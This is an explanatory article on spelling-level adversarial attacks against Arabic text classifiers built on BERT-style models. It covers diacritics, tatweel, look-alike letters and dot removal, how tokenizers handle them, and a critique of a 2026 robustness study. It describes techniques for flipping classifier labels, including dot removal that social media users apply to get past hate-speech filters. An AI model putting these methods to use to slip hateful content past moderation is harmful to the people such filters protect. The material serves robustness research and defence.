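# Spelling-level attacks on Arabic text classifiers: diacritics, dots, letter forms and elongation

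## What can change in Arabic spelling while a reader still understands?

An Arabic text classifier is a program that sorts Arabic writing into categories, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews or "hateful" and "not hateful" for social media posts. A spelling-level attack changes characters in the text so that the program picks the wrong category but a person reads the text much as before. An attacker working in English might replace the letter o with a zero. Arabic allows other changes because writers can add or omit small vowel marks, many letters differ only in their dots, and one character exists only to make words longer. People also write much of their everyday Arabic in dialects that have no official spelling.

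These changes differ in how much they alter a word. A stretched word is still the same word, and an added vowel mark can be correct Arabic, but removing three dots can turn "poetry" into "price". A classifier that changes its answer because a word was stretched has made a mistake, though it may be right to change its answer when the word itself has changed.

### Joined letters and unwritten vowels

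Arabic runs from right to left, and its letters join in print as they do in handwriting, so a letter's shape depends on its neighbours. Most letters have four shapes, one for standing alone and one each for the beginning, middle and end of a joined group. A few, such as ا, د and و, connect only to the letter before them and have two shapes. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text, assigns each Arabic letter one number, or code point, whatever its shape. Display software works out the shapes and the direction.

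The word جميلة (jamīla, feminine "beautiful") is a string of five code points: U+062C for the j, U+0645 for the m, U+064A for the long ī, U+0644 for the l, and U+0629 for ة, a feminine ending that sounds like a short a. The short a after the j has no letter because Arabic letters stand for consonants and long vowels. Readers of ordinary text supply the short vowels from their knowledge of the language.

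Those vowels can determine a word's meaning. *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild* (Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the two-letter word من, which can be min ("from"), man ("who"), manna ("he granted") or mannun ("a favour"). Educated adults can still easily read text that omits the vowels, because regular word patterns, the usual word order and the meaning of the sentence tend to leave only one plausible reading. Using context in this way probably also helps them understand odd spellings.

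### Diacritics and dots

Writers can show the missing sounds by adding diacritics, small marks above or below the letters. Modern usage has nine: three for the short vowels, three for endings in a vowel plus n, one that doubles a consonant (the shadda), one that marks the absence of a vowel, and a rare one for a long a. They are common in scripture, poetry and children's books and scarce elsewhere. Elgamal and colleagues found at least one diacritic on 1.3% of words in news text, 1.4% in United Nations documents, 5.6% in novels, 53.8% in poetry and 82.6% in children's books. Those words had an average of 1.1 marks each in news text and 3.2 in children's books. Native speakers find it more natural to read without the marks, according to *Take the Hint* (2023), a paper on software that restores them. A news sentence with every vowel marked is therefore correctly spelled but looks very different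 from ordinary news text.

Consonantal dots are also small marks above or below a letter, but they distinguish one consonant from another. The letters ب (b), ت (t) and ث (th as in "think") have the same body and differ only in the number and place of their dots. The dots are called i'jam in Arabic, and the bare shape without them is the rasm. Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, write that the dots came into use after the rise of Islam, when people who did not speak Arabic natively took an interest in the religion. Until then, readers relied on memory and context. The dots are compulsory in digital text today, though people sometimes forget one in handwriting.

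Unicode encodes diacritics and dots differently, although they look related on the page. A diacritic is a combining character with its own code point, which follows the letter's code point in the string, and the display software draws it over or under the letter. A dotted letter is a single code point that includes the dots, and the Unicode Consortium never defines a way to split it into a body and dots. A program can therefore delete every diacritic in a text and leave the letters intact, but to remove the dot from ب it has to replace the whole letter with another character.

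### The standard language and the dialects

Whether a spelling is correct depends on the variety of Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic, the common language of media, education and official life, has a well-defined spelling, but it is nobody's mother tongue, as Alhafni, Al-Towaity and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization*. In daily life people speak dialects, which differ from the standard and from each other in sounds, vocabulary and grammar. These fall roughly into Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and North African groups. The standard and a dialect can both be used in one classroom. Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* that mathematics textbooks across the Arab world use the standard language, while teachers do much of their explaining in dialect.

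The dialects are primarily spoken. Social media has brought them into writing on a large scale, but without a spelling standard. A writer can go by the sound of a word or by the related word in the standard language. The feminine form of "small" sounds roughly like zghīri in Beirut, and one can write it by ear as زغيري or follow the standard صغيرة. The standard word for "coffee", qahwa, begins with ق (q), but Beirut speakers replace the q with a catch in the throat, and Alhafni and colleagues reproduce a Beirut sentence in which the word begins with أ. They argue that, typing slips aside, no spelling of a dialect word is truly incorrect. *A Large Scale Corpus of Gulf Arabic* (2016) describes writers as often inconsistent with others and with their own earlier choices.

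The Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA) is a common spelling convention designed for computational work. A corpus of 10,000 sentences from five cities pairs the original spelling with the CODA spelling, which gives some idea of how people depart from any single norm. In the 2,000 sentences from Cairo, the conversion changed أ to plain ا in 608 places, ه to ة in 323 places and ت to ث in 257 places. Abo Mokh and colleagues were less strict in their dialect benchmark and let translators vary the spelling as long as the meaning stayed intact.

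### Six ways to respell a word

The table applies five kinds of change to جميلة and shows a dialect spelling with the word for "coffee".

| Change | Before | After | Does standard spelling permit it? | Can it give a different real word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diacritic added | جميلة | جَميلة | Yes, if the mark is the right one | The letters stay the same, but a different mark can select a different word, as with "from" and "who" |
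| Tatweel inserted | جميلة | جميـــلة | Yes, as a matter of layout | No |
| Look-alike swap | جميلة | خميلة | No | Yes; this one means "thicket" |
| Dots removed | جميلة | حمٮله | No | Sometimes, when every character left is an ordinary letter |
| Alternative letter form | جميلة | جميله | No, though writers often do it | Yes; this one can mean "his favour" |
| Dialect spelling | قهوة | أهوة | Not in standard Arabic; the dialect has no official spelling | Sometimes; Egyptian تلت ("a third") can also be standard Arabic for "it followed" |

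Adding a diacritic lengthens the string. جَميلة, with the short a marked, has six code points, while the bare word has five. Standard spelling permits only the marks that belong to the word, so an attacker who adds marks at random will soon produce combinations that a careful writer would not. Elgamal and colleagues list some that occur by accident in real text, such as a mark before the first letter of a word or two incompatible marks on one letter. They also note that a doubled consonant with a vowel has two marks, the shadda and the vowel, whose order in the string can change without changing how the word looks on screen. Correct spelling puts the shadda first, but the marks were in that order only 59.6% of the time in their news sample, so a program that compares raw strings will treat some identical-looking words as different.

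The tatweel, U+0640, is a short horizontal stroke that extends the join between two letters. Arabic typesetters stretch words to fill out a line, and inserting this character is the simplest way to do it. It has no sound or meaning. Some Qur'anic spellings use it to support another mark, which is about the only case where deleting it does damage. Because the tatweel is not a combining mark, a program that deletes diacritics will leave it in place. An attacker can insert one or twenty, but only some positions look natural. All four joins in جميلة can be stretched, but after a letter such as د, which never connects to the next one, the stroke has no join to extend and stands out. People also stretch words informally by repeating a letter, as in جميييلة for "beauuutiful", but that adds real letters to the string.

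A look-alike swap replaces one letter with a similar one, so the string stays the same length. The word jamīla in the table begins with ج, which has a dot below; خ has the same shape with the dot above. The Unicode Consortium groups letters by their shared bodies, so its tables can be used to find possible swaps, such as د with ذ, س with ش, and ع with غ. More letters look alike inside a word. At the start or in the middle of a joined group, ن and ي have the same small tooth shape as ب and its relatives, and ف and ق also share one body. A swap may produce nonsense, which a reader can perhaps correct, or another real word. Some swaps are also ordinary dialect spelling. The standard word for "two" contains ث, but Cairo writers commonly use ت, which has one dot fewer, because that matches their pronunciation.

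Removing the dots from a whole text requires a conversion table that gives every dotted letter a dotless replacement. When ش loses its dots, it becomes س, an ordinary letter, so شعر (shiʿr, "poetry") becomes سعر (siʿr, "price"). When ب loses its dot in the middle of a word, no letter in the modern alphabet matches the remaining shape, so the table has to use a character such as ٮ (U+066E), which no standard Arabic word contains. The undotted form of jamīla in the table above contains one of these characters, so it is not a word, but its shape fits "beautiful" and "thicket" equally well. Rom and Bar give another example, "carpenter" (نجار) and "seas" (بحار), which become indistinguishable without their dots. They observed social media users removing dots to get past content filters and thought that most native speakers could still follow the text, though they based this on impression rather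 than a reading test.

People use alternative letter forms more out of habit than on purpose. The sign ء, called hamza, stands for a catch in the throat and often sits on the letter alif, as أ or إ, while the form آ adds a long a. Many people type plain ا for all of them. At the end of a word, they also write ه for ة and mix up ى with ي. Standard spelling keeps these forms distinct, and swapping them can change the meaning. For example, سأل is "he asked" and سال is "it flowed", while على is "on" and علي is the name Ali. The hamza is also an exception to the rule about marks and letters, because Unicode has a single code point for أ but treats it as equivalent to plain alif followed by a combining hamza. It does the same for آ with its own mark. A program that splits characters into their parts and then deletes all combining marks will therefore turn أ into ا as a side effect, but leave ب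 unchanged.

### What counts as an attack, and how to measure one

A sentiment classifier sorts texts by the attitude they express, usually as positive, negative or neutral. A hate-speech classifier identifies texts that attack people for belonging to a group, and some datasets add a separate label for language that is merely offensive. Online platforms use hate-speech classifiers to block posts or send them to human moderators. Developers typically build both kinds by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and training it further on correctly labelled examples. An attacker trying to get a hateful post past a filter is interested only in making the classifier label it harmless, whereas researchers testing a sentiment classifier normally count any wrong label as an error.

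Let f(x) be the label that a classifier f gives to a text x, and let y be the correct label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y, f(x′) is wrong, and a reader would give x and x′ the same label. A reader may give two texts the same label even if their meanings differ. For example, "I love his poetry" and "I love its price" differ in Arabic only by the dots on one letter, and both are positive. Researchers who check only whether readers would keep the label will accept this pair, while those who require the same meaning will reject it.

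In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's output, which is either a label alone or a label with a probability. The attacker typically changes one word, submits the text, keeps the change if the probability of the correct label has fallen, and repeats until the label flips or the permitted changes run out. A white-box attacker also has the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate which change will do the most harm. Removing every dot in a text, or marking every vowel, requires no search because the attacker applies one rule everywhere without consulting the classifier. Experiments with fixed rules measure how well the classifier handles a style of writing, while a search looks for the weakest point in each text and so should do more damage for the same number of altered letters.

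Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate starts from the texts it labelled correctly before the attack:

attack success rate = (texts with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (texts with f(x) = y)

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack flips 300 of those 900 while the other 100 stay wrong. Accuracy falls 30 percentage points, from 90% to 60%. The attack success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33.3%. Dividing by all 1,000 texts instead would give 30%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a success rate.

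Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 50 posts in 1,000 are hateful, a classifier that labels every post harmless is 95% accurate but finds none of the hateful ones. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by giving each class equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of texts in the class that are given the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The classifier above has an F1 of about 0.97 on harmless posts and, by the usual convention, 0 on hateful ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.49. Some tasks leave a class out of the average. For the sentiment data that Rom and Bar used, the official score averages F1 over only the positive and negative classes, so it is not directly comparable with a macro-F1 that includes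 the neutral class.

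## Why does a small spelling change alter what a classifier receives?

A neural network calculates with numbers, so a classifier's software first converts the text into numbers. It splits the text into units and looks each one up in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each entry has an ID and a vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts to suit the task. The ID doesn't encode spelling, so if جميلة ("beautiful") is entry 412 and خميلة ("thicket") is entry 9,077, the network has no direct way to tell that the two words differ only in the position of a dot.

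The effect of a respelling depends heavily on whether the classifier splits text into whole words, pieces of words, or single characters or bytes.

### Whole words

Alshemali and Kalita, in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, attacked two word-level classifiers of Arabic book reviews. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of adjacent words. The other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes words in order and updates a running summary; this one processed the text once in each direction. Both networks represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers.

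A classifier of this kind has a dictionary of words from its training data. It maps every string outside the dictionary to the same unknown token, and so to the same vector. Alshemali and Kalita point out that 28 letters allow about 28ⁿ strings of length n, far more than any dictionary holds. For four letters, the average word length in their reviews, that is 614,656 strings. Most of them are not words, so a misspelling will often produce a string that the dictionary lacks.

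A made-up example shows how a spelling change can flip a label. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores to get s, and calculates the probability that a review is positive as 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). The review is رواية جميلة, "a beautiful novel". "Novel" scores 0.1 and "beautiful" scores 2.0, so s is 2.1 and the probability is 0.89. If someone stretches "beautiful" with a tatweel, the classifier instead uses the unknown token's score, say −0.3 because rare words and typos occurred more in negative reviews in the training data. Then s is −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and the label changes to negative.

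A CNN or LSTM combines word vectors in a more complicated way, but its input lacks the same information. Marking a vowel, stretching the word and swapping a letter for a look-alike all produce the same unknown token, unless the new string is in the dictionary. In a long review, other words can still express the opinion, so one unknown word should matter less than it does here.

### Pieces of words

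BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses a vocabulary of common words and word pieces, so a rare word can enter the network as several pieces instead of one unknown token. Most of the Arabic models in this field follow BERT's design. One of them, *AraBERT* (Antoun, Baly and Hajj, 2020), learns from unlabelled text. The training program selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the originals well from the context. To build a classifier, Antoun, Baly and Hajj place a marker at the start of each text, take the last layer's vector at that position, and feed it to a small extra layer that outputs a probability for each class.

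Many BERT models split words into pieces with a method called WordPiece. The tokenizer starts at the first letter and takes the longest matching entry in its vocabulary. It then repeats this from the letter after that match, using entries that stand for the continuation of a word. If it reaches a character that no entry covers, it discards the pieces already found and replaces the whole word with the unknown token.

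The table uses an invented toy vocabulary that contains the word جميلة, the beginnings جم, ج and خ, and the continuations ميلة, لة and ي. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries. The toy vocabulary has no entries for diacritics or the tatweel, as if it had been built from text without them. The fourth column adds both as continuations, as if the text had included them. The last column gives the number of characters that a character model would receive.

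| Spelling | Word dictionary | WordPiece, no marks in vocabulary | WordPiece, marks in vocabulary | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, جميلة | Known word | جميلة | جميلة | 5 |
| Diacritic, جَميلة | Unknown | Unknown | ج, then the mark, then ميلة | 6, one of them new |
| Tatweel, جميـلة | Unknown | Unknown | جم, then ي, then the stroke, then لة | 6, one of them new |
| Look-alike swap, خميلة | Unknown | خ, then ميلة | خ, then ميلة | 5, one of them different |
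| One undotted letter, جمٮلة | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5, one of them different |

A correct diacritic can disrupt tokenization more than a wrong letter, because the tokenizer's vocabulary almost certainly includes every ordinary letter but may lack diacritics and the tatweel. The dotless ٮ is even rarer in modern text, and Rom and Bar found that the tokenizer they tested produced unknown tokens for such letters. If undotting only turns ش into س, the word will still break into known pieces, because س is an ordinary letter.

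SentencePiece, another common tokenizer, limits the damage from a missing character. In the form that several multilingual models use, it chooses the most probable way to split a text. Only the character missing from the vocabulary becomes unknown, and the letters around it can still form pieces. With the toy vocabulary, the undotted word would become جم, then an unknown token, then لة, so the network would still receive part of the word.

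Splitting a word into pieces can hurt classification even when every piece is in the vocabulary. The whole word جميلة may have appeared often enough in the pretraining text for the network to learn where it occurs, while the sequence of ج, a vowel mark and ميلة appeared rarely. The network's later layers can combine neighbouring pieces, but probably do so better for combinations that were common in that text. Splitting also makes the sequence longer. Twenty tatweels in one word could add twenty tokens, unless the vocabulary has entries for runs of them.

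The number of Arabic entries in a model's vocabulary may matter too. *ARBERT & MARBERT* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi, 2021) counts about 5,000 Arabic pieces in Google's multilingual BERT and 60,000 in AraBERT. With only 5,000 pieces, multilingual BERT has to split many everyday words into fragments even when they are spelled normally. A swapped letter might then change one fragment and leave the others intact, while in AraBERT it might break up a word that was a single token. This would make the smaller vocabulary less sensitive to a swap, but also less informative on clean text. It is a plausible reason for differences between the models, though the vocabulary counts alone cannot establish it.

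### Characters and bytes

A third design uses no vocabulary of words or word pieces. Clark, Garrette and colleagues (2022) introduced CANINE, an encoder (the kind of network at the core of BERT) that works directly on the sequence of characters. They argue that subword tokenizers do not suit all languages equally well and that any fixed vocabulary may limit how well a model can adapt. Each respelling in the table adds or replaces one character in CANINE's input and leaves the others unchanged.

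A network can also take bytes as input, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store characters. In UTF-8, the usual storage format, a basic Arabic letter takes two bytes, so جميلة takes ten. The letter ج is stored as 216, 172 and خ as 216, 174, so the look-alike swap changes one byte of the ten. A diacritic or tatweel adds two bytes.

A tokenizer can also start from bytes and merge common sequences into longer tokens. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documentation explains that a byte-level tokenizer needs no unknown token because it can represent any input. But if the tokenizer merges bytes into word pieces instead of processing text character by character, a respelled word can still reach the classifier in unfamiliar pieces.

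Even a true character model has no built-in rule that a tatweel is meaningless or a vowel mark is optional. It has to learn this from examples, and a small change in the input can still change the output a lot. Working with characters preserves more of the original text, but only experiments can show whether a trained network uses that information well.

### Clean-up inside the tokenizer

Some BERT tokenizers change the text before splitting it into tokens. This step is usually called accent stripping, because it turns é into e. *Why Google Bert's tokenizer can get muddled sounds*, by nishio, reproduces Google's code for it. The code converts the text to a Unicode form that splits compound characters into a base and its marks, then deletes every character in the category "nonspacing mark". nishio came across the step in Japanese, where it turns the sound "de" in the word for "model" into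 "te", because Japanese writes the difference with a small mark.

In Arabic text, the code deletes the diacritics and, as a side effect, reduces أ, إ and آ to plain ا. It also turns ؤ into و and ئ into ي, so سؤال ("question") becomes سوال. It keeps tatweels and consonantal dots, and it does not merge ة with ه or ى with ي.

A BERT tokenizer's lowercase setting can determine whether it removes Arabic diacritics. According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, a tokenizer with no explicit setting for accents strips them only if it also lowercases text. Arabic has no capitals, so a developer could turn on lowercasing with only Latin text in mind and delete every Arabic diacritic as a result. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, which documents a different library, describes the same link and warns that lowercasing is wrong for "cased" models, which distinguish capitals from small letters.

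Accent stripping prevents an attacker from changing a classifier's label just by adding diacritics that the stripping removes. Let c be the clean-up step and g everything after it, so that the classifier's label is f(x) = g(c(x)). If an attacker turns x into x′ by adding only these diacritics, then c(x′) = c(x), so f(x′) = f(x), however badly the network handles diacritics. If such a classifier still loses accuracy in a diacritics experiment, the cause must lie outside g. The attack may have changed something else, or another program may have processed the marked text before it reached the tokenizer.

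### Five models and their clean-up

*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tests attacks on classifiers built from AraBERT, MARBERT, CAMeLBERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-T. These five models differ in how they clean their input and in the text they were trained on.

**AraBERT** was trained on edited standard Arabic. Its first version used about 24 GB of text, mostly news, with about 70 million sentences from many Arab countries. Version 0.2 used 77 GB, and its model card (Hugging Face, *bert base arabertv02*) lists Wikipedia, a large web crawl and several news collections. In a developer's copy of its settings (malmarjeh, *transformer / tokenizer_config.json*), lowercasing is off and the accent-stripping option is unset, so this tokenizer keeps diacritics by default. The model card recommends running a separate cleaning program before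 training or testing. Without that step, the tokenizer receives the raw characters.

What the classifier receives also depends on the version of AraBERT. Versions 0.1 and 0.2 take words as written, while versions 1 and 2 need a program named Farasa to separate prefixes and suffixes first, according to *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026). Arabic attaches the article to the noun, and Antoun and colleagues wanted to avoid storing "book" and "the book" as unrelated entries. In an example for version 2 on Hugging Face, the cleaning program splits المكتب ("the office") into ال and مكتب. A respelling might also cause Farasa to split a word in the wrong place before the tokenizer receives it.

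Abdul-Mageed and colleagues trained **MARBERT** on one billion tweets drawn at random from a collection of about six billion, requiring only that each contain at least three Arabic words. The tweets amounted to 128 GB of text in standard Arabic and many dialects. They kept non-Arabic words, deleted the diacritics, and replaced web addresses, user names and hashtags with placeholders. They did not change the spelling in any other way, so tatweels, repeated letters and everyday misspellings stayed in.

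MARBERT's tokenizer appears to strip accents, so the model seems to ignore diacritics and the difference between أ and ا even if the user doesn't normalize the text first. A copy of its settings in Keleg's *Sentence-ALDi / tokenizer_config.json* turns lowercasing on and leaves the accent option unset, in which case the tokenizer strips accents by default. The copy very probably belongs to the published model, because it gives its source folder as "MARBERT_17M" and Abdul-Mageed and colleagues trained MARBERT for 17 million steps. ARBERTv2, a later model from the same group, has identical settings in Hugging Face's *tokenizer config*.

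The attack studies use **CAMeLBERT-Mix**, the version of CAMeLBERT trained on the widest range of Arabic. In *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021) combined 107 GB of standard Arabic, 54 GB of dialect and 6 GB of classical Arabic. The dialect text includes telephone transcripts, text messages, online comments and tweets. They deleted all diacritics and tatweels before building a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, and did not use accent stripping.

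The model's vocabulary probably has no entries for diacritics or the tatweel, and its tokenizer does not remove them, so one such character is likely to turn an entire word into the unknown token. Inoue and colleagues avoided the problem with diacritics in their own sentiment experiments by deleting them from the tweets beforehand, but it remains for anyone who passes unprocessed text to the model.

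**Multilingual BERT** (mBERT) was trained on Wikipedia. Google released an older version that covers 102 languages and ignores capitals, and a newer one that covers 104 and distinguishes capitals from lowercase. Alajmi and colleagues say theirs covers 104 languages, so they probably used the newer one. Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* confirms that this version is case sensitive, so its tokenizer should not strip accents. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues report that 153 million of its 1.5 billion training tokens are Arabic. The Arabic text is all standard Arabic, and an encyclopedia has few of the spellings that people use on social media.

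**XLM-T** (Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2021) is XLM-R trained further on 198 million tweets from May 2018 to March 2020. XLM-R is a multilingual model trained on web pages, which probably included a small amount of Arabic dialect. Barbieri and colleagues excluded tweets with links or fewer than three tokens but did not select by language, so Arabic is only one part of the collection. XLM-R's SentencePiece tokenizer has 250,000 entries, about 14,000 of them Arabic, and does not include BERT's accent-stripping step. The tweets may well have contained diacritics, since Barbieri and colleagues mention no step to remove them.

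| Model | Main pretraining text | Arabic entries in the vocabulary | Does its tokenizer delete diacritics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT v0.2 | 77 GB of news, Wikipedia and web pages, mostly standard Arabic | About 60,000 | No; users can run a separate program |
| MARBERT | 128 GB of tweets, standard and dialectal | 100,000 | Very probably |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | 167 GB of standard, dialectal and classical Arabic | At most 30,000 | No; users have to delete them first |
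| Multilingual BERT, cased | Wikipedia in 104 languages | About 5,000 | No |
| XLM-T | Web pages, then 198 million tweets, in many languages | About 14,000 | No |

The published settings may not match what was done in a particular experiment, because researchers can override them or add steps. Alajmi and colleagues describe a single procedure in which they split words with Farasa and then tokenized the text with SentencePiece. But MARBERT, CAMeLBERT and multilingual BERT all come with WordPiece vocabularies and would receive the wrong IDs from any other tokenizer. The researchers may have used each model's own tokenizer and described it loosely. They also do not say which version of AraBERT they used, although Farasa segmentation suits only versions 1 and 2.

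### Clean-up or experience?

A model can resist a respelling because its software removes the change or because the network learned to handle it. Alajmi and colleagues favour the second explanation for MARBERT, which was the most robust of their five models against diacritics and look-alike swaps. They suggest that training on varied dialects and mixed scripts prepared it for swapped letters, but they did not test this separately.

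Practice with careless spelling would not explain MARBERT's resistance to changes in diacritics, because Abdul-Mageed and colleagues deleted the diacritics from the tweets before training. Accent stripping is a much better explanation, since it removes the marks before the text reaches the network. It leaves consonantal dots alone, however, so MARBERT's resistance to look-alike swaps must come from something else. Practice with careless spelling is a reasonable candidate there, as is the model's large vocabulary.

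There is some indirect evidence that the kind of pretraining text matters. Inoue and colleagues trained versions of CAMeLBERT on the full 107 GB of standard Arabic and on a quarter of it, and both averaged 79.2 across twelve tests. How closely the pretraining text resembled the test material mattered more than how much of it there was. Those tests used unaltered text, however, so they did not measure whether a model that does well on ordinary tweets can also withstand an attack.

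Comparing MARBERT with AraBERT cannot separate the explanations, because the two models differ in pretraining text, vocabulary and accent stripping. A fairer test of experience would compare AraBERT v0.2 with the variant described in Hugging Face's *bert base arabertv02 twitter*, which had the same pretraining text plus 60 million tweets in several dialects. To test accent stripping, researchers could run the same MARBERT classifier with stripping on and off. If its accuracy on text with diacritics collapsed when stripping was off, the protection would have come from the stripping rather than from anything the network had learned.

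## How much harm do added or removed diacritics do?

When Alajmi and colleagues added diacritics to tweets, AraBERT's accuracy at judging their sentiment fell from 94% to 2%. MARBERT lost only 5 percentage points under the same kind of attack. A simple remedy is to delete the marks before the classifier runs, which the researchers appear not to have done. Removing diacritics from text that already has them had only small effects in the few experiments that tested it.

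### Five models and six attacks

The dataset combines two published collections of Arabic tweets, in standard Arabic and in dialect, with each tweet labeled positive or negative. It has about 16,000 tweets, roughly 14,700 for training and 1,080 for testing. Alajmi and colleagues deleted numbers, punctuation, emojis and non-Arabic characters, separated prefixes and suffixes with Farasa, and tokenized the result. To balance the two classes, they sampled fewer tweets from the larger one and more from the smaller one. They fine-tuned all five models with the same procedure and stopped early to keep the models from memorizing the tweets.

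Next they altered a subset of the data in six ways. Three attacks change characters by inserting diacritics, swapping look-alike letters, or respelling words to suggest another dialect. Two replace whole words, either with synonyms from AraBERT or, for conjunctions, with others of similar meaning. To decide which word to replace first, the researchers used SHAP, which hides one token at a time and measures how the classifier's output changes. The last attack rewrites the sentence with AraT5, a text-generating model.

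Their example of the diacritics attack adds marks to five of the six words in a sentence meaning "a friend is the one who comforts you in hard times". They do not explain how the program chose the marks and their positions, or whether the marks had to be correct. AraBERT and MARBERT did not receive the same marked-up tweets, because the researchers generated separate examples for each of the five models in every attack except paraphrasing.

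| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of accuracy before | Average change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 92 | 98% | 15% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 80 | 84% | 15.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | 87% | 45% | 42 | 48% | 10% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 29 | 31% | 33% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 5 | 5% | 28.5% |

The fifth column equals the attack success rate if no wrong answer became right. The last column is based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, presumably divided by the text's length.

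Paraphrasing cut MARBERT's accuracy to 14%, the largest fall of the five models, and replacing important words with synonyms cut it to 60%. Its resistance to diacritics therefore probably has a narrower cause than general robustness.

### Worse than guessing

AraBERT's 2% accuracy and CAMeLBERT's 15% are far below what guessing between two labels would achieve, so unreadable text alone should not explain them. If the marks turned every word into the unknown token, AraBERT would receive nearly the same input each time, predict nearly the same label, and be right on about half of a balanced set of tweets.

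The most likely explanation is that the program added marks to a tweet, checked the classifier's label, and repeated this until the label changed. Alajmi and colleagues say the attack ignores which characters matter most, but such an attack can still use the classifier's output to decide when to stop. They do not state a stopping rule. Nearly all the attacked tweets may also have belonged to one class, with AraBERT switching to predicting the other. They do not report how many attacked tweets were positive and how many were negative.

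In the table, XLM-T's tweets changed by 33% on average, so the attack must have allowed at least that much change. Multilingual BERT still classified 45% of its tweets correctly. If those tweets had all received the maximum number of marks, they alone would have brought its average change to at least 0.45 × 33%, or about 15%, but the average was 10%. Perhaps the averages cover only the tweets whose label flipped, in which case a few marks were often enough to change multilingual BERT's label. The limit may also have differed between models.

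If the program did search, the 2% applies to an attacker who can test many spellings on the classifier before posting one. It is not an estimate of how well AraBERT would do on a vowelled poem or children's story, where nobody chose the marks to mislead the classifier.

The researchers probably attacked far fewer than 1,080 tweets. When they repeated the diacritics attack after adversarial training, they reported accuracies of 22.61%, 30.43%, 55.65%, 73.04% and 95.65%. Each matches a whole number of tweets out of 115 (26 ÷ 115, for example, is 22.61%), while no whole number out of 1,080 gives 22.61%. The subset therefore probably had 115 tweets or a multiple of that. If it had 115, each tweet would be worth 0.87 percentage points, and MARBERT's 5-point fall would amount to about six tweets. The falls for AraBERT and CAMeLBERT are far too large for this to matter.

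### The missing clean-up step

The original tweets contained no diacritics, so the models saw none during fine-tuning. Alajmi and colleagues note that their cleaning does not affect such marks, which means nothing in the procedure removed the ones that the attack added. The results also suggest that the marks remained, since deleting them would have restored the original tweets and left AraBERT's accuracy unchanged.

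Many Arabic systems delete diacritics before processing text. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as historically common and cites the papers that introduced AraBERT and CAMeLBERT as examples. Those two models lost the most accuracy in the experiment. Anyone who deletes diacritics first, as the models' developers did, is safe from an attack that only adds diacritics. But anyone who downloads either model and gives it unprocessed text can see similar losses.

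Alajmi and colleagues argue that passive defences such as grammar checkers have difficulty detecting inserted diacritics. A rule that deletes diacritics from every text doesn't need to detect the insertions.

Putting the marks in a standard order is a milder form of clean-up, but it would not have helped here because it leaves every added mark in place. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, recommend it because two professionally made Arabic collections store the same word with its marks in different orders. Unicode normalization, a conversion available in most programming languages, always puts the vowel before the shadda, so words that look identical become identical strings.

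The differences among the four models that lost the most accuracy roughly fit what is known about their tokenizers. A single mark can probably turn a whole word into the unknown token in CAMeLBERT, and perhaps in AraBERT too. Multilingual BERT and XLM-T seem to break marked words into small pieces. Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens in a Qur'anic verse with and without its diacritics. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer produced 47 tokens with the marks and 12 without, although three of the 12 were unknown. XLM-R's tokenizer, which XLM-T also uses, produced 77 with the marks and 26 without. The small pieces are unfamiliar input but preserve the letters, which could be why these two models lost 42 and 29 points while the other two lost 92 and 80.

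### Why did MARBERT lose so little?

The most likely reason is that MARBERT's tokenizer deletes diacritics, as Keleg's copy of its settings implies. But deleting them should have prevented any loss, and MARBERT still lost 5 points.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the subset had 115 tweets, an accuracy of 94% means seven errors. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would make seven or more errors in well under 1% of random samples of that size.

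Alternatively, the attacked tweets may have been harder than the rest of the test set. The researchers may also have replaced MARBERT's own tokenizer with SentencePiece, as their description implies. Or they may have run Farasa after adding the diacritics, which could have changed how it split some words before MARBERT's tokenizer deleted the diacritics. The simplest check would be to find MARBERT's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the attacked tweets. If that was also 94%, the attack did not change MARBERT's overall accuracy.

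XLM-T is more likely to have learned to handle diacritics, if the tweets it was pretrained on included them. But the way it splits words could be enough to explain its advantage over AraBERT.

### A suspiciously high starting score

MARBERT's score of 99% before the attack is higher than its published results on similar tasks. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues tested it on four two-class sentiment datasets, and its accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 96.2%. On ArSAS, one of the two collections that make up the new dataset, its F1 was 93 out of 100, though that test had three classes.

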